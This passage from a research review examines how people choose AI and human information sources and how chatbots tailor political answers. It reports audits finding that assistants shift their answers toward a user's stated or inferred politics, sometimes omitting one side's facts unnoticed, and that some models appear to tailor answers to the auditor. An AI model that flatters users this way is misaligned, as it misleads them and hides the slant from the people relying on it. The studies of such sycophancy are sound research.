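Merely stating a view therefore had little effect on these answers, but a yes-or-no format can hide changes in emphasis. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that on policy questions, models' answers largely followed the user's stated lean. Ministral, Qwen and GPT amplified that lean, but Grok overrode it with its own, and Sonnet and Muse tended not to reach a verdict.

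The grammar of a prompt can also affect the answer. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that models agreed with users more when the prompt was a statement rather than a question, and more when it was in the first person. Ben might therefore get a more independent answer to "Does rent control cause shortages?" than to "I think rent control causes shortages." His original question, "Why does rent control lead to housing shortages?", is harder to classify because it is a question but assumes that rent control causes shortages.

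### Whether people ask a follow-up question

This would matter less if people who got a one-sided answer then asked for the other side. In a chat, Ben only has to type "What would tenants say?", and the results from Adas and colleagues suggest that models usually comply when a user asks them to challenge a view. Experiments that show people a single answer don't give them the chance to ask.

The donated ChatGPT conversations that Amani and colleagues studied averaged 4.8 exchanges each, but the study doesn't report how often people used follow-ups to ask for an opposing view. They could have used all of them to get more detail on the same side.

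Other evidence gives some reason for doubt. Everyone in the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues had to make at least three queries, and the chatbot users' queries still favoured their own views overall. Leung and Urminsky had some participants do a second search about caffeine. If people had used it to look at the other side, their final beliefs should have depended less on their original ones. Instead, the correlation between original and final beliefs was 0.73 with a second search and 0.58 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had only 130 participants, who used Google rather than a chatbot.

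People who use chatbots also seem to look less at other sources. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people using ChatGPT visited fewer outside websites than people using Google, but were equally good at choosing the best of several options. For *The Chat-Chamber Effect* (2025), which used the older ChatGPT 3.5, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos asked participants to find out how many openly LGBTQIA+ politicians had held elected office in India or Ireland. Some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong but fitted what participants already believed, and participants didn't check them.

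People may fail to ask for the other side because they don't realise their first question was slanted, rather than because they want to avoid the answer. When Leung and Urminsky described a "Search Broadly" button to 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in using it. People who say this might not use the button in practice, but a company could test whether they want the other side by having its assistant offer the opposing case after a one-sided question and counting how many people accept.

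## Experiments on which AI sources and which versions of the news people choose

Ben chooses a source before he types a question, and he might be willing to consult an assistant but not the tenants' union. Researchers have tested this kind of choice by having people choose between an AI and partisan humans, or between chatbots with different politics. Others have let people set the slant of their news, which shows what they prefer when they aren't limited to what publishers offer.

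### AI advisers against partisan humans

*Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports three studies. In the first, a nationally representative sample of 1,054 American adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In the second, 284 people chose between sources in a political fact-checking task with incentives. They preferred AI to sources from the other political side by 0.47 standard deviations, and to sources from their own side by 0.23.

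The second preference is more surprising because people in most selective exposure experiments turn to their own side. Participants recognised that the AI and the partisans were equally competent, so superior knowledge can't explain it. The researchers' explanation is that people see an AI as belonging to neither side, so they don't hold its identity against it. Fordham University's *Laura Globig*, a page about a researcher who presented the studies, suggests that people know humans may be biased, including those on their own side.

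In the third study, 277 people did a nonpolitical task, sorting shapes into categories. They still preferred AI to political opponents, by 0.19, but no longer preferred it to their own side. People therefore seem to doubt their allies only on political questions, but to be somewhat reluctant to consult opponents even about shapes. Since the task involved no unwelcome arguments to avoid, part of that reluctance must be about the opponents themselves.

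The researchers also modelled how people reached their choices, to separate an initial leaning from one that develops during the decision. Participants built up evidence against the partisan advisers as they deliberated, rather than favouring the AI from the start. An AI could therefore lose its advantage if people had reasons to hold its politics against it too.

Perceived neutrality may also matter more to some groups than others. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large online experiments in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both, and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation. The experiments date from the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, before chatbots were widely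 used, so conservatives may respond differently now.

### AI as a news outlet

People were much less keen on AI when it appeared as a publisher. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts in September 2024. Half the participants said which post in each pair was more trustworthy, and the other half said which they would rather read.

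Each post had a headline and came from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News". Participants read that AI generated everything in AI News without human intervention. The researchers randomly varied the outlet, the named author, the topic and the slant of the headline, except that Fox News never carried pro-Democratic headlines and MSNBC never carried pro-Republican ones. If a source had no influence on people's choices, they would choose its posts in half of the pairings that included it.

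| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Own side's outlet | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Other side's outlet | 40% | 42% |

The differences between AI News and the other side's outlet were small enough to be due to chance. Results were similar for divisive topics, such as abortion, and less divisive ones, such as infrastructure. Even participants who trusted AI in general rated AI News no better than the opposing outlet.

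People were also 11 percentage points more likely to trust a post, and 10 points more likely to read it, when it had a human byline than when it had a note that AI had generated the article. When their own side's outlet disclosed that AI had written an article, people still trusted the article more than those from other outlets, but they were no more likely to choose to read it.

These results conflict with the fact-checking task, in which people preferred AI to sources from either side. One possible reason is that people welcome a machine that helps them check a claim but not one that replaces journalists. Zoizner and colleagues cite earlier findings that readers consider fully automated news less credible than news in which AI only helps with the text. AI News also had no reputation and was competing with famous brands. An experimenter could find out which difference matters by offering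 the same AI to some people as an adviser and to others as a publisher.

Ben's assistant is more like the adviser, since he consults it about his own question. But people in the fact-checking task were choosing whom to ask, and Ben could prefer to ask an AI and still reject the tenants' case when the AI presents it.

### Opposing arguments from ChatGPT

*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three online studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. The first examined the prompts that two samples, of 508 and 533 people, wrote on topics such as immigration. It found limited evidence of selective exposure and no evidence of selective avoidance. This fits Leung and Urminsky's finding that most people's search terms are neutral.

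People were selective once they saw answers. In the second study, 970 people read ChatGPT responses that agreed with their views, opposed them or were balanced. They rated the opposing responses as the least credible, and reading one made them seek more information that agreed with their views afterwards. In the third, 495 people saw previews of arguments from ChatGPT and chose more that supported their views than opposed them.

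Every argument came from ChatGPT, so distrust of a partisan source can't explain why people found the opposing arguments less credible. The results fit two other explanations. People may have been defending their views. They may also have trusted ChatGPT less because it said something they didn't expect, as Anna did with the new outlet in the earlier example. Under either explanation, Ben might choose an assistant because of its reputation for neutrality, but give that reputation less weight after the first unwelcome answer.

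In all three studies, people with more intellectual humility (recognising that their own views could be wrong) were more open to diverse information, whether or not they agreed with it.

### Choosing between a left-wing and a right-wing chatbot

An assistant can look partisan. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes two fact-checking chatbots that the researchers built on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to convey a left-wing perspective, while the other did the same for the right. The researchers didn't tell participants that the bots had political leanings, but they listed examples of each bot's outlets, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other.

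In one study, 293 Americans chose either a left-wing or a right-wing bot to check eight political headlines. The left-wing bot attracted 88.8% of liberals, and the right-wing bot attracted 64.2% of conservatives. The left-wing bot also attracted 75.4% of moderates, so the higher figure for liberals may partly reflect that bot's broader appeal rather than greater selectivity. Conservatives were about 40 percentage points more likely than moderates to choose the right-wing bot. Liberals were only 13 points more likely than moderates to choose the left-wing one, though so many moderates chose it that this gap could not have exceeded 25 points. The study offered no neutral bot, so it can't show how many people wanted a partisan one.

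In the other study, 412 people had to use both bots, each for four headlines. They rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale, then questioned the bot about it and rated it again. When the bots gave correct verdicts, trust in true headlines rose by an average of 0.93 points and trust in false ones fell by 0.78.

The bot's politics made little difference to these changes. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot shared the participant's politics, but He and colleagues describe the difference as negligible and found none for false headlines. The clearest exception was that when true headlines were far from a participant's own politics, a bot that also seemed politically distant raised trust in them less than one that seemed moderate.

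Many people who wouldn't have chosen the opposing bot could therefore still learn from it. But the bots gave verdicts on factual claims, and both had instructions to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. Whether rent control is fair isn't a purely factual question, so Ben might give a left-wing bot less credit there.

The bots also persuaded people when they were wrong. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. The right-wing bot correctly identified 80–86% of true headlines across the two studies and the left-wing bot 88–91%, so choosing a bot for its politics also affected how often people were misled.

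### An app that lets readers set the slant

People who choose between two bots are limited to options someone else has set. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) gave people sliders that changed the text itself. This is the most direct test so far of what happens when AI tailors news to people's stated preferences. Three of the researchers also ran the newsletter experiments described earlier, in which people seemed to want both accuracy and confirmation of their views.

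Their app, TailorMadeTimes, used GPT-4o models to rewrite articles from the Associated Press, a news agency. The default version, called Regular, was a neutral summary of about 300 words. Readers could use the sliders to make all articles simpler, more entertaining, more positive or more negative. One group could also choose a liberal or conservative version. A second group had a "Facts Only" version instead, which removed opinions and subjective wording. Readers could change only one of these features at a time.

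One article covered Republican lawmakers' worries about the Trump administration's cuts to government. The conservative version described the reforms as "ambitious" and the lawmakers' concerns as "thoughtful", while the liberal version emphasised criticism that the reforms went too far. The slant was usually mild. When human raters compared a political version with the Regular one, about 70% correctly identified which was more liberal or more conservative, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

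The experiment ran in two waves, in late 2024 and early 2025, with 3,478 Americans who downloaded the app. For the first ten days, they could earn $1 for each day they read at least three articles, whether or not they used the sliders. They could then keep using the app for another ten days without payment. The researchers gave 747 people the political sliders and 718 the Facts Only slider. The other 2,013 formed a control group, in which each person received one randomly chosen, unlabelled version throughout and didn't know that other versions existed. Nobody learned about the sliders until after installing the app, so an interest in customising news couldn't determine who ended up in which group.

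### What readers asked for

During the paid period, people with the political sliders spent 37% of their time on the Regular version, 17% on the liberal one and 8% on the conservative one. Most of the rest went to the entertaining, simpler and more positive versions, and 2% went to the more negative version.

Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version and 38% on Regular. Republicans spent 25% on the conservative version and 39% on Regular. Partisans used the sliders almost exclusively to get their own side's account of an event, rather than to compare it with the other side's.

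In a typical laboratory experiment, which offers no neutral article, the same people might have seemed almost completely one-sided. When they could choose a neutral version, they spent about 1.6 times as long on it as on their own side's version.

However, Regular was the default, and some people may have left the sliders alone. The Facts Only group provides a check on this, because its members had to choose that version deliberately. They spent 46% of their time on it and 18% on Regular, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

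No group could choose between Facts Only and slanted news, so that 46% doesn't show that people preferred Facts Only. But some people who would have chosen their own side's version seem to have accepted one that promised to remove opinion. In the first group, Regular and the two political versions together took 62% of people's time. In the second, Regular and Facts Only together took 64%, and the shares of the other versions hardly changed.

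Participants may have wanted a slanted version to correct for news they already considered biased. Those who had said before the experiment that the news was too liberal spent more time on the conservative version, and those who had said it was too conservative spent more time on the liberal one. Readers who care only about accuracy would do the same if they thought most news was biased in the other direction.

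The name "Facts Only" probably also helped, since few people would say they want news with fewer facts. In the control group, where articles had no labels, this version accounted for 21% of reading time after the payments ended, compared with the 17% or so expected from an even split between the six versions. Among people who could select it by name, the share was about 50%. The 21% and 50% figures aren't fully comparable, because people in the control group couldn't switch versions, only read more or less of the one they had.

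Among people given the political sliders, non-voters spent only 8% of their time on the liberal and conservative versions, compared with 27% for voters. They spent 48% on the entertaining and simpler versions, twice the voters' share. This group included only 105 non-voters, but the results suggest that making an assistant easy to follow may do more to reach people who avoid politics than making it agree with them.

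### Why the app didn't polarise people

People with sliders were more satisfied with their news than the control group, by 0.19 standard deviations with Facts Only and 0.09 with the political versions. But neither kind of slider changed how people felt about the other party, how far their opinions on five issues followed party lines, or how well they did in a news quiz. The estimates for polarisation were close to zero and fairly precise.

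Part of the reason may be that people read so little slanted text. They used the app for about four minutes a day, and those who could choose the political versions spent a quarter of that time on them. Over ten days, that is roughly ten minutes of slanted news each. Most participants will have seen far more politics elsewhere, especially since the first wave ran around a presidential election.

The design also excluded slant in the choice of what to report, which may be the most important kind. Chopra and colleagues showed every reader the same selection of stories so that they could isolate the effect of presentation, and checks found that about 96% of the core facts in each version also appeared in the other. A Republican who chose the conservative version would still learn of a Republican scandal, but in gentler words. By contrast, the Fox News viewers in Broockman and Kalla's study changed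 their views most on subjects where CNN reported things they had not heard.

An assistant can tailor the facts as well as the wording. If Ben asks for news about rent control, the assistant could leave out every story about evictions. The experiment can't show whether people would ask for such omissions, or how months of them would affect people's beliefs.

Participants also knew which slant they had chosen because the app labelled it, and knowing this might lead readers to discount what they read. An assistant that infers a user's politics from earlier conversations provides no such label.

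Finally, the participants were not typical news readers. They made up about a fifth of the 17,854 people who completed the first survey, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to download the app. However, the participants' existing news diets resembled those of American internet users in general.

### Whether assistants could split by party

If liberals and conservatives each preferred an assistant with their own politics, the market could split along political lines, as cable television has. Shin's survey found almost no party gap in chatbot use, but it didn't show whether the two sides use different chatbots.

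Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1.67 million requests made on X between February and September 2025, in which users asked one of two chatbots to check a claim. Those who asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. The reverse was true of those who asked Perplexity, a chatbot from a separate company.

The two bots' answers differed less than this sorting might suggest. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and one called the claim true while the other called it false 13.6% of the time. By comparison, human fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64% of ratings in a sample of 100 posts. Both bots were also more likely to rate posts as inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts, so Republicans who turned to Grok did not always get answers that favored their side.

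The name still affected how people received the answers. *@Grok Is This True?* includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which fact-checks from both Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. An AI can thus stop seeming neutral once people associate it with a political side, which fits the model of how people chose advisers.

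Some AI products already differ in content. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. The Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. The author's apparent politics followed the politician's about twice as closely on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Other AI systems use such reference works, so a slant in one could spread to assistants whose users never chose it.

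*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares six deployed systems and finds that developers also differ in how far they let assistants engage with political questions. These differences could give partisans a reason to switch assistants.

There is little evidence yet that offering a political slant attracts more users than offering neutrality. In a separate experiment in December 2024, Chopra and colleagues described versions of their app to 5,005 people and counted how many downloaded it. The download rate was 6.8% for an app without sliders, 9.4% for one whose sliders included political slant, and 9.7% for one with Facts Only in place of political slant. Both sets of sliders also offered simpler, more positive and more entertaining news, so the political option may have added little or nothing.

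A single assistant can offer several slants on the news, while a television channel has to choose one for all its viewers. Democrats and Republicans could therefore keep using the same assistant and still read different accounts of the same events. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with more than one persona, notes that researchers have hardly studied whether varying the persona would reduce bias and sycophancy.

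## Audits of what assistants say to users with different politics

Researchers test whether an assistant adapts its answers to people's politics by asking it the same questions on behalf of different users. Audits can also show whether the answers lean one way for everyone and how much of a debate they cover. An assistant might give two users with different politics the same left-leaning answer, or give them opposite answers that average out to neutral.

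### Tailoring in people's own accounts

In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. Some were about candidates' positions, the effect of tariffs or a recent Trump rally, and others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

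The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model received all four answers together in random order, without labels showing which had drawn on memory.

The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT never gives the same answer twice. Suppose memory has no effect, and Anna's answers score 0 or −1 with equal probability. An answer with memory and one without will differ half the time, so the average gap between them will be 0.5 points. A researcher could mistake this for an effect of memory. But two answers in the same setting will also differ by 0.5 points on average, and subtracting this baseline from the first gap correctly gives zero.

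After this correction, turning memory on changed the slant of answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, about as much as if one answer in twelve had moved one point that way and the rest had not changed. Memory changed the slant most on questions about news.

The judges found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance one time in four if memory made no difference. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. Tone and sources hardly differed, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, as CITP also reported.

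Some answers changed much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on, so tailoring made the answer more balanced. CITP picked these cases as illustrations, and they may not be typical.

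A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. If ChatGPT had information about the politics of only one user in ten, and its answers to those users shifted by a full standard deviation, the average shift across all users would still be 0.10 standard deviations.

The results are preliminary, and they cover only the effect of memory, not any tailoring based on a user's name or location. Political scientists wrote the questions, so the audit misses any slant users would have put into their own questions.

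### Telling the model who is asking

Audits that state the user's politics in the prompt have found much larger shifts. According to Fortune (2025), *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" swayed models' answers to varying degrees.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (April 2026) gave standard political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each question with no information about the user, then again with an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table covers 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans had disagreed most.

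| What the prompt said about the user | Questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' than Republicans' |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. The researchers' main measure is the distance between a model's answers and those of each party's supporters. On that measure, the conservative label moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one.

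That could be because the models started closer to the Democratic end and had less room to move left, not because they are more sycophantic toward conservatives. At the midpoint of each range, the progressive label raised the Democratic share from 73.5% to 89%, or 58% of the way to the maximum. The conservative label lowered it to 28.5%, or 61% of the way to zero. Relative to the room available, the two labels had similar effects on this measure.

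Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models infer who is asking even when the prompt contains no information about the user. The researchers asked models which answer the user would want to hear. With no information about the user, the models picked the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive user and 19% for a conservative one. When asked to describe the likely user, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Part of the left-wing lean that audits find may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to the auditor, although a model's account of its guesses may not match what produces its answers.

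A model could also treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift but doubt that it explains all of it, partly because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right. That evidence is weak, because if the models were simply following such an instruction, those that started furthest left would also have the furthest to move.

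### Identity and opinion

Landlords might be expected to oppose rent control, but some support it. An assistant could tailor its answer to a user's identity as a landlord or to their opinion on rent control. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the influences of identity and opinion in 13 models.

The researchers produced 450 short news items that contained evidence for both sides of a policy question, then asked the models for an opinion on each. In one condition, the model also received a profile describing the user as one of nine political types that Pew had identified among Americans, such as "Committed Conservatives". In another, the user argued for one side without revealing an identity. A third condition combined the profile and the argument, and a fourth left both out. Three AI judges scored the answers from −10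 (left) to +10 (right).

All 13 models changed their answers based on the user's identity alone, but those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to stated opinions. Kimi K2.5's answers to different types of user were as much as 15.8 points apart, compared with 4.6 for Llama 3.3. When users stated an opinion instead, Llama's answers moved toward it, with a gap of 10.3 points between right-leaning and left-leaning users, while Kimi's moved away from it, with a gap of 5.2 points. Testing only with stated opinions would therefore have missed most of Kimi's tailoring.

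A user's identity sometimes influenced the answer more than the opinion they expressed. When a Committed Conservative argued for a left-wing position, answers from Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right. Similarly, a landlord who wrote in support of rent control could get an answer that favored landlords. These figures are less certain than the others because the judges agreed less often when a prompt included both identity and opinion.

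Tailoring to identity may also be harder for users to notice. Answers omitted one side's facts or arguments 9% of the time when the model had no information about the user, 20% when it had only the user's identity and 28% when it had only the user's opinion. Having both shifted answers less than the sum of their separate effects. But the models were instructed to give an opinion and not to mention the user's political type, which made hidden tailoring more likely than in normal use.

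### Six models, different policies

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (September 2026) covers 7,500 conversations with models from six developers. Scripted users revealed their politics gradually over seven messages, as people usually do. They then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. AI judges placed each answer about abortion on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), or recorded that the model had declined to take a position.

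| Model | Abortion answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average position across groups of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Every model that took positions gave more conservative answers to more conservative users. Claude also took positions more often with strongly conservative users, in 35% of its answers to them compared with 3% of its answers to everyone else.

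An answer that sets out both sides without choosing one counts here as taking no position. Such an answer may be the most useful kind for someone like Ben, because it includes the case he would otherwise miss. However, some models had shown a leaning before the question came up. By the last message in which users described their views, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones.

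How much the models adapted their answers to the user depended heavily on the topic. All six agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six condemned Nazism even to a sympathiser. On climate change, four of them gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost the same answer, in line with the scientific consensus. Gemma took a position in only about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 when the user was a strong sceptic. The models can evidently tailor their answers, as they did on pizza, so when they don't, it is probably because of how developers trained them.

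### Why real accounts show smaller shifts

The audits use different scales, so their results aren't directly comparable. But a label that turns a mostly Democratic set of answers into a mostly Republican one clearly has a larger effect than ChatGPT's memory had in November 2026.

Test prompts contain much more political information than most accounts do. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened new ChatGPT accounts and repeated simple statements of opinion up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved nothing to memory. It stored a note that the user strongly supported abortion rights only after a discussion of eight messages.

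Once the accounts held a set of such views, ChatGPT's answers on other subjects reflected them. It used words like "economy" and "local" more often with the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the Democratic one. The study tested only eight questions on GPT-4o, whose memory worked differently from the current system's. It does show that ChatGPT can use memory to tailor answers to a user's politics when the account contains little else. In an ordinary account, the same views might be scattered among hundreds of conversations about work and cooking.

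Where the information about a user's politics appears also matters. A political label directly before a question looks relevant to it and may look like an instruction. With a remark made months earlier, the assistant has to determine whether it is relevant to a question about the Senate.

Questionnaires also force a choice. If a model has to reply with a single letter, a slight change in its leaning can flip the answer. In a reply of several paragraphs, the same change might only reorder the arguments or add a sentence.

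The studies also make different comparisons. CITP compared the answers each person got with and without memory, while the prompted audits often compared the answers given to users at opposite ends of the political spectrum. If memory moves the answers Anna gets 0.10 standard deviations to the left and the answers Ben gets 0.10 to the right, the gap between them grows by 0.20.

Finally, most prompted audits access models through a developer interface, without the instructions and tools that companies add to their consumer products. None of the audits varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The prompted results show what models can do when given clear political information, while CITP's result is a better guide to what ChatGPT's users were getting in November 2026.

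### Which way assistants lean on average

The results of these audits depend heavily on how researchers question the assistants. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a test by the design studio Convovo. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

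These percentages measure how consistently a model leans, but not how strongly. A model that always leaned slightly toward the Democrat would choose the Democrat every time. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. CITP found two recommendations in 576 answers, which supports that objection, at least for people who don't insist that the chatbot name a candidate.

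Models look more moderate when they do ordinary writing tasks. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes research in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues in Swedish politics. Five usually ended up near the middle of the parties' positions, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites a similar contrast from a 2026 study by Joel Barmettler, in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

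The political middle also differs between countries, so a model that is moderate by Swedish standards could look left-wing to an American. MIT researchers who collected chatbots' answers about the midterms thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias, according to Hsu in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

### Whether chatbots pull people away from the extremes

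An assistant's political lean matters less for polarisation than how its answers compare with its users' views. In a March 2026 Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch reported that all the chatbots tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts. This was true of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, which leaned centre-left, and of Grok, which leaned centre-right.

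No real users took part. The analysis started from tens of thousands of survey responses, which came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). A critical article in UnHerd (2026) by the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes the next steps. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, and gave half of them beliefs taken from the survey. These simulated users discussed political subjects with each chatbot. The analysis then calculated each user's new view as

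new view = 0.8 × original view + 0.2 × chatbot's position.

Under this formula, users always move towards the chatbot's position. If the chatbot takes the same position with everyone, the gap between any two users shrinks by exactly 20%. The evidence in the analysis is therefore the positions the chatbots took. If they had fully adopted the views of radical users, the formula would have shown no moderation, so the result suggests that they didn't.

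Rosen-Birch mainly objects to the analysis's 20% figure for how far users move towards what a chatbot says. The figure comes from a persuasion study in Science, but that study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and didn't find that users move that far towards whatever a chatbot says. Rosen-Birch also doubts that language models can stand in for people, since the models tend to be agreeable and seek consensus, and argues that the analysis ignores sycophancy.

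Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, worry more about how assistants will change. They accept that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but point out that researchers designed those chatbots to challenge people. A company that earns money from ads has a reason to keep people talking, and agreement may do that better than argument. OpenAI began showing ads to free ChatGPT users in early 2026, and within six weeks was earning from them at a rate of more than $100 million a year. The company says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger is that ads will gradually influence design decisions, as they believe happened at Facebook. Their prediction about incentives could prove correct even if Burn-Murdoch was right about the chatbots of March 2026.

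### How an assistant can lean, tailor and still moderate

A sycophantic assistant can still moderate its users' views. Suppose views on rent control run from −10 (strongly in favour) to +10 (strongly against), with Anna at −8, Ben at +8 and Carla at 0. An assistant gives Anna an answer at −3, Ben one at +1 and Carla one at −1. On average, its answers lean towards rent control by 1 point, and it shifts its answers to Anna and Ben towards their own views. The table shows what happens under two assumptions about how people respond.

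| | Anna | Carla | Ben | Gap between Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View before | −8 | 0 | +8 | 16 |
| Assistant's answer | −3 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| View after moving a fifth of the way to the answer | −7.0 | −0.2 | +6.6 | 13.6 |
| View after adding a fifth of the answer's slant | −8.6 | −0.2 | +8.2 | 16.8 |

Under the first assumption, the Financial Times formula, both Anna and Ben become more moderate because the answers they get are less extreme than their own views. The assistant could tailor its answers far more and still have this effect, as long as its answers stayed closer to the centre than its users' views.

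The second assumption is that an answer works as a set of arguments. Ben reads slightly more against rent control than for it and becomes slightly more opposed. Under this assumption, the same answers push him and Anna further apart. This fits Leung and Urminsky's results on slanted searches better, but people with views as strong as Ben's might react differently.

The disagreement between Burn-Murdoch and the critics therefore depends partly on how people with strong views respond to an answer that mildly agrees with them, which no audit can determine. The effect of ChatGPT's memory is likely to be small either way, because CITP's estimates imply that memory moved the answers given to Democrats and Republicans apart by less than 0.2 points on the scale from −3 to +3.

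### How much of a debate the answers cover

A balanced answer can still leave out most of a debate. If an assistant always gives the same two arguments for rent control and the same two against, Anna and Ben will each hear the other side, but neither will hear any other arguments from it.

In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025), Wright and colleagues measured how varied the claims of 27 models were, using 155 topics connected with 12 countries and 200 ways of phrasing a request taken from real chats. Newer models tended to make more varied claims than older ones, and smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones, but nearly all the models offered less variety than a basic web search. Letting a model retrieve documents before it answered increased the variety, though the gain differed between countries.

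These results describe what many users would see collectively, not how much one person would learn from one answer. Few people read every result of a web search, so an assistant's summary could cover more than the two or three pages a user would have opened. But a summary can also give one side more prominence, as Gemini and Google's AI Overviews sometimes did in the earlier comparison.

The range of views in an answer also depends on its sources, which vary with the model and the question and are hard to predict from a model's political reputation. In the Convovo test, Grok used a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and posts or pages from X in 41%, according to Bot Mutiny. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. They found that Grok used the New York Times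 heavily, while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

### What developers aim for and test

The main American developers all say they want their assistants to be neutral. Vivek reported in Digital Trends in June 2026 that Google said it builds Gemini to avoid favouring any ideology, Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, and OpenAI said ChatGPT is objective by default. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, include the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits".

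*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic check their models. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts, covering each subject in five versions with different political slants, and grades the answers for bias. On rent control, the versions might range from a tenant's angry complaint, through a neutral question, to a landlord's angry complaint. Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions and compares the answers. It has published scores for its own and competitors' models on even-handedness and how often they refuse.

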